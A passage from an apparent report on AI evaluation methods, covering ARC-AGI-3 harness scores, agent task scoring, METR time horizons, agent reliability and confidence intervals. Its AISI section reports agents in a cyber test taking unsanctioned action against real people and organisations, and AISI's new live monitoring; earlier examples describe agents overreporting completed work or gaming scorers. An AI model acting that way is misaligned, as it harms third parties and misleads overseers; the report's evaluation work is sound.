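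Chollet accepted part of the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software built for the benchmark but thought it fair to use general settings available to any customer, as long as the tester reported the settings and the cost.

When Astra launched on 3 September, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games and the cost of each run, rounded here to the nearest $100:

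| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort levels as well as different harnesses. At maximum effort, the gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affects the score, and even the lowest-effort run scored higher than every run on the Standard harness. Astra could work out the games when it kept its earlier reasoning, so its main difficulty on the Standard harness seems to have been keeping track of what it had learned.

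ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with its own company's memory features. It expects a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) to need only the Standard harness. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the human figure on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize still declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

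OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. This is right for somebody deciding whether to buy Astra, but less useful for measuring progress, because the older scores come from the Standard harness. TNW points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, when the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%. But the Standard harness puts models that depend on their earlier reasoning at a disadvantage. TNW also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia, so Astra's lead over Opus 5 may partly reflect the software around the models. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, which is the best solution as long as readers only compare scores of the same kind.

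### Why the cost belongs beside the score

A model can often raise its reasoning score by using more compute. After OpenAI released o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering, ARC Prize concluded that comparing systems by their answers alone was no longer enough. The problem is particularly clear in ARC-AGI-3, which counts only moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* notes that thinking between moves carries no penalty, so a model that spends $1,000 planning a move gets the same score as one that spends $1 planning the same move.

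Astra's 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. So Astra used moves more efficiently than people did but was about 27 times as expensive. The comparison is rough, because most of the testers' fee paid for their time and willingness to take part.

More effort or a higher price doesn't guarantee a better result. In the table, Astra's run at maximum effort on the Standard harness cost just over half as much as its medium-effort run and scored far higher. In ARC-AGI-2 results from June 2025, ARC Prize listed o3-pro at 4.9% for $7.55 per task and o3 at 6.5% for $0.83, both at high effort.

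The cost per task can mislead if a model fails often. Suppose model A costs $1 per problem and solves 20%, while model B costs $3 and solves 90%. A then costs $5 per solved problem and B costs $3.33. If the user can't tell which answers are right, A's real cost is higher, because someone has to check them.

Prices also change without any change in the model. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's Argon scores 53 on an index that combines several tests, the same as Astra. Argon costs $1.99 per task with a 50% launch discount and would cost $3.98 without it, while Astra costs $3.26. Argon also writes 62,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. If evaluators record the tokens, price and date, readers can recalculate the cost when the discount ends.

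## Scoring autonomy

A test of autonomy has many steps, and one early mistake can ruin the rest of the run, although a capable model may notice and fix it. A model can therefore be good at each part of a job and still fail the whole job.

Suppose Northfield also wants an agent to move all 20 of a doctor's Tuesday appointments to Thursday and email the patients. A prompt and an answer key won't be enough to test this.

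### What an agent task needs

The agent needs tools, here a calendar and an email program. It also needs a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where its actions can't affect real patients. The evaluator has to reset the sandbox before every run, or the second run would start with the appointments already moved. A scaffold passes the model's actions to the tools and the results back to the model, within a set budget. The evaluator must also define the end state, which is how the calendar and the outbox should look when the agent stops.

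Scorers usually check the end state because the agent's own account of it can be wrong. An agent that moved 18 of the 20 appointments may report that it moved them all. Northfield's scorer would check that all 20 are on Thursday, that each patient got an email with the right time, and that the rest of the calendar is unchanged. Test authors can easily forget the last check because they tend to think about what the agent should do. Without it, an agent could make room by deleting Thursday's existing appointments and still pass.

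Checking only the end state leaves the agent free to choose its method, but it misses harm along the way. An agent might open 300 medical records it had no reason to read and still produce a perfect calendar. To catch this, the evaluator has to check the transcript as well.

Agent tests are slow to run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that its testing process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff choose a scaffold, adjust it on a small practice set, then launch about 1,000 runs on a separate set of tasks. Those runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks and tasks turn out to need repairs. Staff also check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated.

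The tasks have also become longer. OSWorld is a benchmark of office work on a desktop computer. According to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper on its second version, agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. The benchmark hosts its own copies of 31 websites, so a redesign of a real site can't change the test.

Some of the tasks also require the agent to ask a user for information or permission, and a language model plays the user. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used Qwen3.7-plus as the agent, the simulated user and the grader for the parts that need one. A different model playing the user might give vaguer answers and make the task harder, so the choice of simulated user is part of the protocol.

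### Full completion and partial credit

An evaluator can count only finished tasks or also give partial credit for unfinished ones. OSWorld 2.0 reports both. Its binary score counts a task only if the agent earns full marks, while its partial score averages the marks on all tasks.

Northfield could give 50% of the marks for moving the appointments, 30% for the emails and 20% for leaving the rest of the calendar alone. These would be the scores of four invented agents:

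| Agent | Moved | Emailed | Rest unchanged | Partial credit | Full completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Yes | 100% | Yes |
| Misses one patient | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | Yes | 96% | No |
| Sends no emails | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Yes | 70% | No |
| Does nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Yes | 20% | No |

Under full-completion scoring, the last three agents all get the same failing score, although the second nearly finished the job. Partial credit separates them, but an agent that does nothing still scores 20% because it gets credit for leaving the rest of the calendar unchanged. Evaluators can find this baseline by running a program that stops immediately, much as they calculate the score for blind guessing on a multiple-choice test.

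The 70% for the third agent is also misleading. If nobody tells the patients, 20 people will turn up on the wrong day, and Northfield would be better off with the agent that did nothing. Partial credit depends on weights that the test's author chose, and the author can't always foresee which combinations of finished parts are useful.

The choice between partial credit and full completion depends on whether someone will fix the unfinished work. If a receptionist checks the calendar afterwards, an agent that does 96% of the job saves a lot of time. If nobody checks, full completion is the better score for Northfield. Partial credit is also useful when a test is so hard that no model finishes anything, since it can still show progress.

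Suppose a reader sees two OSWorld 2.0 scores, 20.6% for full completion and 72.6% for partial credit. The second looks three and a half times as good, but both could belong to the same agent. If it finished 20.6% of the tasks and earned an average of 65.5% of the marks on the others, its partial score would be:

0.206 + 0.794 × 0.655 = 0.726

Without more information, a partial score of 72.6% is compatible with any full-completion rate from 0 to 72.6%. The agent might have earned 72.6% of the marks on every task and finished none, or finished 72.6% of the tasks and earned nothing on the rest. No formula can convert one score into the other, so comparing two agents requires the same kind of score for both.

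Even two scores of the same kind may not be comparable. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports results for only the 82 of 108 tasks that work offline, and scores tasks that failed during set-up as zero. *LongHorizon-Harness* covers all 108 tasks but uses an earlier release of the benchmark. It also lets the agent run commands, whereas most of the official baselines rely on clicking and typing on the screen. A single command can rename 500 files, so part of any advantage over those baselines may come from the extra tool.

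A language model determines 11.53% of the total OSWorld 2.0 score, so grading errors can affect an agent's result. Their effect on full completion could be larger. If an agent does everything right on a task but the grader wrongly rejects one small part, the agent loses a few points of partial credit and its entire binary score for that task.

### Steps reached and runs finished

The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack that McFadyen and colleagues used, raises a different form of the same problem. It takes place on a cyber range, a practice network that imitates a real organisation's computers. AISI used to rely mainly on public capture-the-flag exercises, which were too simple and too unlike real networks for its purposes. AISI's custom ranges contain several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025).

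A model's performance on a range can be scored by the average number of steps it reaches or by the share of runs it finishes. These scores can rank models differently. Suppose that on a 32-step range, model A finishes 4 of 10 runs and gets stuck at step 8 in the other 6, while model B gets stuck at step 24 every time. A averages 17.6 steps and B averages 24, but only A completes the attack. The share of finished runs is more useful to a defender who wants to know whether an attack can succeed. Someone tracking progress towards a completed attack will learn more from B's average of 24 steps than from its zero share of finished runs.

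The two scores also grow at different speeds. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps and its run ends at the first failure:

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 98% increases the average number of steps completed by about half but nearly triples the share of finished runs. A modest improvement in a model can therefore look like a sudden jump if the evaluator reports only finished runs. This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry them. One very hard step can stop every model at the same point for months, and the average will rise quickly once a model gets past it.

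A run that completes 16 of 32 steps may have done much less than half the work, because the early steps might take a human expert ten minutes each and the late ones several hours. Publishing the last step each run reached, and the expert's time for each step, would solve most of these problems.

Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News* reports that Claude Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, a simulated industrial control system, in about 3 of 10. The site had not checked these figures against AISI's own publication, so they are provisional. They also don't show how far the failed attempts got, and these could have ended at step 5 or at step 31.

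### METR's time horizon

Steps are hard to compare across tests because each test's author decides what counts as a step. METR uses human working time instead. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model would have a 50% chance of completing.

METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as √(2 × 8), or 4 hours.

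Next, the model attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. About 230 tasks belong to some 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

METR then fits a curve that links the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The logarithm means that going from 1 hour to 2 counts as much as going from 8 hours to 16. With base-2 logarithms, the curve is:

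success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how fast success falls with each doubling in length. METR's software finds the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. (METR uses natural logarithms, which changes the value of β but not the curve.)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The curve predicts these success rates:

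| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below the 50% horizon of 4 hours, which is 240 / 2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. With a slope of 1.2, it would be 1 hour 48 minutes. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how long a task someone could sensibly give them.

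On the original curve, the 99% horizon would be just over a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

### What a four-hour horizon means

A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 4 hours. Reading it as the time the model works alone is a common mistake (METR, 2026). Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 4-hour task may take the agent less than an hour. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

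The 4 hours are the time a capable newcomer would need, because METR's testers don't know the project beforehand. An employee who knows the code might finish the same job in a fraction of the time. The tasks are also cleaner than most office work, with complete instructions and a result that software can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

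Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as contrived and the human sample as small and biased towards METR's own peers. The criticism of the tasks is fair, and METR largely agrees with it. The problems with the sample matter most for the absolute time horizons. If the testers took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be double what it should be, but the growth rate would be unchanged. If the bias were larger for long tasks than for short ones, it would distort the growth rate too.

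The 2025 paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January post estimated that they grew about sixfold over the following nine months, equivalent to doubling every three and a half months. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but the horizons differ between fields. A 4-hour horizon for programming is therefore poor evidence that a model can do four hours of legal work.

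### The 2026 correction and the end of the scale

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The old method penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow (METR, 2026). A strong model passes most of the tasks, so there is little data on what it can't do, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. Anyone comparing a horizon from before the correction with a later one should use METR's corrected figures for both.

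In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, although it occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though its results had improved. This happened because failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. The 80% horizon rose with the change, as one would expect, almost doubling to over 2 hours.

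A handful of tasks can affect a model's horizon just as much. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. The drop came almost entirely from a few research-engineering tasks, on which Opus did far better than its predecessor. METR suspects that Opus is just unusually good at this kind of task. Simple checks for contamination found no sign of memorisation, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the tasks.

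Human times are another weak point, especially for long tasks. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take, and few of the longest tasks have measured times. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have overestimated lengths, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high. Correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

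No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. If a model passes nearly every task, the evaluator knows that its horizon is long but has few failures from which to estimate the 50% point. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It published that warning on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last model in its update log. Anthropic has reported METR's estimate for that model as at least 16 hours. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider the figures robust.

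The most capable models are now beyond the range where the method works well. A model listed at 20 hours might have ranked above one listed at 30 if the tasks had been slightly different. Adding longer tasks would fix this, but people have to work on each one for days, and some won't finish.

### Consistency from one run to the next

Researchers at Princeton University distinguished between failing the same tasks every time and failing different ones each run, and this distinction also applies to time horizons. METR found that GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did some of both. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed around a third, always failed around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

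Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat consistency as a quantity of its own. This is the Princeton study behind the comment to NIST, now with 15 models. It measures outcome consistency by running each task several times, calculating the share of successes p, and averaging this over the tasks:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task's consistency is 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Suppose agents A and B each attempt ten tasks five times. A always passes six tasks and always fails the other four, while B passes every task three times out of five. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but A's consistency is 1 and B's is 0.04.

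An agent that fails every task also has perfect consistency, so consistency is useful only alongside accuracy. Consistency also depends on the number of runs. If an agent has an even chance of succeeding at each task, its expected consistency is 0.2 with five runs and 0.5 with two, because a few runs often agree by luck. Evaluators should therefore compare consistency only between agents that had the same number of runs.

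Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in the study:

| Group | What it measures | How the researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Run the same task five times |
| Robustness | Tool failures, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Compare accuracy with and without the change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task |
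| Safety | Rule violations, severity of violations | Have a language model check the transcripts |

Discrimination is whether an agent is more confident on the tasks it passed than on those it failed. An agent that passes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which tasks to check. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

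Rabanser and colleagues average the first three groups into an overall reliability score and keep safety separate. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would look excellent in an average.

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and dated from early 2024 to mid-2026. They attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it.

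Over those two years, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, which often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already solved. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their token use varied a lot. However, recent models were better calibrated, and they broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

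Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their runs vary more. The formula may also contribute, since a weak model that reliably fails the hard tasks gets a perfect consistency score on them. Reporting consistency separately for tasks a model usually passes and tasks it usually fails would help distinguish the two explanations.

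The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and a scaffold with a self-checking step might have produced more consistent results. Still, the finding matters for anyone who wants an agent to issue refunds without supervision.

### AISI's new controls and its older scores

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The agents had internet access, which had been standard in AISI's cyber tests because a human attacker would have it. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding finer network controls to its ranges, live monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

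The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described the recent security changes and the remaining work in a post on 1 October. The changes make the tests safer but also alter the protocol, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. The problem mostly affects the cyber ranges, because AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations.

The changes could raise or lower scores. An agent that can't download a tool or look up a manual may fail a task that it would have solved in June. But checking the tasks could raise scores, because in a number of the July runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. An agent with a correct prompt has a better chance.

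When a live monitor stops a run, the evaluation needs a rule for scoring that run, just as it does for refusals and crashes. In an older test without a monitor, the same run would have continued and might have succeeded. Publishing the number of stopped runs would let readers see how much monitoring could have affected the score.

As with the corrected FrontierMath, rerunning some older models would connect the old and new scores. Suppose an older model finished 50% of its runs before the changes. After them, it finishes 40% and a new model finishes 55%. Comparing the published scores would show an improvement of 5 percentage points, but the difference under the same controls is 15. Several older models would be better than one, because a model that relied heavily on online information will lose more than one that didn't. If the older models are no longer available, AISI could mark a break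 in the series, as statistical offices do when they change a survey.

The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, by 12 October, so these comparisons will matter soon. If Argon does worse on a range than an older model did, the controls could be part of the reason.

Other testers may make different choices about internet access. Irregular, a company that runs cyber evaluations, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes a debate among AI labs and security firms about whether to connect their sandboxes to the internet at all. If AISI restricts access while others allow it, the same model could get different scores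 on very similar ranges. Testers should therefore publish with each score what the agent could reach online and whether a monitor could stop the agent.

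## Putting an uncertainty on a score

New network controls can move a model's score, but so can luck. Suppose model A answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, which is 70%. On another 200 questions of the same kind, it might have scored 66% or 75%. The standard error measures this variation. When every answer is either right or wrong, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of items. For model A, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, so A's runs from about 64% to 76%. If a researcher repeatedly drew 200 new questions and calculated an interval from each set, about 95% of the intervals would contain A's true score, meaning its average over all questions of that kind.

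*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought these standard methods together for AI evaluations. Miller, who works at Anthropic, complained that the industry prints the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance.

### Items, attempts and conditions

A's score could change because the test contained different questions, because A gave different answers to the same questions, or because conditions such as the prompt changed.

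Suppose A always gets 112 of the 200 questions right, always gets 32 wrong, and gets the other 56 right half the time. Asking every question five times and averaging the marks removes most of the luck on those 56. It doesn't help if the 200 questions happened to be unusually easy. Miller separates the two effects:

standard error = √((B + W/K) / n)

B is the variance in A's success rate between items, W is the average variance between attempts at the same item, and K is the number of attempts. In this example B is 0.14 and W is 0.07.

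| Test | Answers needed | Standard error, all questions of this kind | Standard error, only the questions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 attempt | 200 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 200 items, 2 attempts | 400 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 200 items, 5 attempts | 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 items, unlimited attempts | – | 2.6 | 0 |
| 400 items, 1 attempt | 400 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 items, 1 attempt | 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

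For a claim about all questions of this kind, new items are a much better use of money than repeated attempts, provided good new items exist. The last column is for a narrower claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people who quote a score want to describe the model's ability, so they need the wider interval, which is the one for generalized accuracy.

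How much extra attempts help depends on how consistently the model answers a given question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models tended to get a given word problem about tables consistently right or consistently wrong, but they were less consistent on problems about logical validity, so repeated attempts would help more there.

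Repeated attempts at each item narrow the interval most when little of the variance comes from differences between items. In July 2026, the job site Indeed published a simulation of an extreme case on its engineering blog, with a system that was almost equally unreliable on every input. Five attempts at each of 200 inputs cut the width of the interval from 12.7 points to 5.9. In real data from MMLU-Pro, the share of the variance that came from differences between questions ranged from about 0 to 0.9. At 0.9, even unlimited attempts would narrow the interval by only 5%. A small pilot with several attempts per item will show how large this share is for a given evaluation.

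Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. At zero, A would get each of its 56 uncertain questions either always right or always wrong. If these split evenly, A would still score 70%, but the standard error would stay at 3.2 points however many attempts the evaluator ran. The temperature alone can also change the expected score, which rises from 67% to 75% in one of Miller's examples. When the model answers in a single token and the provider reveals probabilities, a better method is to use the probability of the right answer as the question's score, which removes the variation between attempts.

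If every run uses the same prompt, adding items or attempts won't show how much the score depends on the prompt. Suppose A's true average varies between reasonable prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points. As an estimate of A's average across such prompts, the score from a single prompt then has a standard error of √(3.2² + 3²), or 4.4 points. Running the same questions once with each of five prompts and averaging the results would reduce the standard error to about 3.1 points, partly because each question then gets five attempts. If the customer will use only one prompt, the evaluator can test that prompt and ignore this source of variation.

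### Questions that come in groups

The calculations so far assume that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that they concern 50 documents, with four questions on each. If A misreads a document, it will tend to get several of its questions wrong, so four answers about one document contain less information than answers about four different documents. For groups of equal size m, with a correlation r between answers in the same group:

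clustered standard error = standard error × √(1 + (m − 1)r)

With a correlation of 0.5, A's standard error grows by a factor of √2.5, from 3.2 points to 5.1. The interval is now 60% to 80%, and the 200 questions are only as informative as 80 independent ones. Writing four more questions about each document would only reduce the standard error to 4.9, while adding 50 documents with four questions each would reduce it to 3.6.

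Miller gives a formula for groups of any size. It takes every pair of answers in the same group, multiplies their distances from the average score, and adds the products to the variance. In results from Anthropic's models, clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller concluded that the intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report were probably too narrow for reading tests because they were calculated without accounting for the grouping.

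### Comparing two models

Model B answers 148 of the same 200 questions correctly, or 74%. The questions are again independent, so B's standard error is 3.1 points. If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.2² + 3.1²), or 4.5 points, and a 4-point lead would be very weak evidence that B is better.

But they took the same test, and their results on individual questions are more informative:

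| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 134 | 6 |
| A wrong | 14 | 46 |

The models mostly find the same questions easy. If the test happened to contain many easy questions, both scores would rise and the gap between them would hardly change. The first calculation ignores this and treats the shared luck as if it could help one model and hurt the other. A paired comparison takes the difference between the models on each question, which is 0 for the 180 questions where they agree:

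paired standard error = √((share of disagreements − difference²) / n)

This gives √((0.10 − 0.04²) / 200), or 2.2 points. Pairing has halved the standard error, and without it the evaluator would need about four times as many questions for the same precision. Pairing requires both models' marks for each question.

B's lead is 1.8 standard errors, still short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so the 95% interval for the difference, 4 ± 4.4 points, just includes zero. An exact calculation is less favourable to B. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses split 14–6 or more unevenly 11.5% of the time. A 15–5 split would have met the 5% threshold, because a split at least that uneven happens only 4% of the time.

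This doesn't show that the models are equal, because the interval also includes a lead of 8 points. If every possible split of the disagreements seemed equally likely beforehand, a simple Bayesian calculation gives B a 96% chance of being the better model. The usual test allows for error in both directions, so it would need 97.5%. The result is good enough reason to choose B if both models have the same price, but anyone planning to publish a claim that B is better should collect more data first.

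A common but poor way to compare two models is to check whether their separate intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference only when they don't. With 200 questions and A at 70%, B would need a lead of about 12 points to meet that rule, compared with about 8.5 under the ordinary test for separate samples and even less under a paired test. The rule rarely produces false alarms, but it misses many real differences.

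Pairing and clustering can be combined. If the differences between A and B had a correlation of 0.2 within each document, the paired standard error would rise from 2.2 to 2.8 points. Miller uses both methods in an invented comparison of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test with 5,000 questions and trails by about 3 points on two smaller tests. Of the three differences, only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance, even though Dreadnought scores higher on two of the tests.

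### When the test is small

If a model gets 10 out of 10, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. That interval is too narrow, because a model with a true score of 70% would get 10 out of 10 about 3% of the time. With 9 out of 10, the interval runs from 71% to an impossible 109%.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It works backwards, including every true score under which the observed result would be reasonably likely:

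(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. A score of 10 out of 10 then gives an interval of about 72% to 100%, and 9 out of 10 gives 60% to 98%. GPT-6 Astra's score of 40 out of 41 on FrontierMath Tier 4 gives 87% to almost 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how often such intervals contain the true score. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the ordinary formula when there are many independent questions. The researchers simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true scores and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. With 100 questions, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so less often. The Wilson interval performed well at every size.

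A simple Bayesian interval also performed well. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible score is before the test, and updates it with the results. Bowyer and colleagues used a uniform prior, which treats all scores as equally plausible. For a result of 10 out of 10, this gives an interval from about 71.5% to 99.8%, almost the same as Wilson's. The Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the ordinary ones even when the researchers simulated mostly strong or mostly weak models, for which the uniform prior was wrong. This result bears on the objection that the choice of prior is arbitrary.

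The bootstrap, another popular method, recalculates the score thousands of times, each time using items drawn at random from the test's results, with repeats allowed. Bowyer and colleagues found its intervals too narrow on small tests, while Indeed found them accurate with 100 to 400 inputs. These results are compatible because Indeed's simulated system had a true score of 70%, whereas Bowyer and colleagues included scores close to 0% and 100%, where intervals from small samples are least reliable.

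For small tests with grouped questions or paired models, only Bayesian methods that accounted for the grouping or pairing reached their stated 95% coverage in these simulations. The small-sample problem affects larger tests too. The comparison of A and B has 200 questions, but all the evidence about which is better comes from 20 of them, so the exact calculation differed from the formula.

Miller and Bowyer et al. agree that the ordinary formula works with thousands of independent items. Bowyer et al. decline to set a minimum number of items, because it depends on the score and on how the questions are related. For a single score, the Wilson interval takes one line of code and is no worse than the ordinary formula on a large test, so evaluators may as well always use it. For A's score of 140 out of 200, it gives a range of 63% to 76%.

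### How many items to use

An evaluator can work out beforehand how many items a comparison needs. The first step is to choose the smallest difference worth detecting, such as 4 points. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number of independent items is then:

n = 7.85 × variance of the per-item difference / (difference to detect)²

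The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. In the example, the variance of the per-item difference is 0.10 − 0.04², or 0.098. If the models went on disagreeing at about that rate, these would be the requirements:

| Difference to detect | Items, same test for both | Items per model, separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 120 | 490 |
| 4 points | 480 | 1,970 |
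| 2 points | 1,930 | 7,900 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many items. The first row is a rough estimate because 120 items would produce only about a dozen disagreements. The 200-item test was too small. If B really is 4 points better, a test of that size has only a 44% chance of showing it, and it can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

Miller's full formula divides the variance between attempts by the number of attempts, as in the earlier calculation. In an invented test with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten reduces the detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.5. Miller's other example needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, so Miller suggests at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. Most tests of agents have far fewer, so they can only distinguish models whose scores are far apart.

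The evaluator should also choose a stopping rule before seeing any results. Checking for a significant difference after each 20% of the items, and stopping as soon as one appears, raises the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. *Don't Pass@k* suggests adding attempts until the interval reaches a width chosen in advance. This is safer because the evaluator doesn't stop the moment one model happens to be ahead.

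### Sharing information between groups

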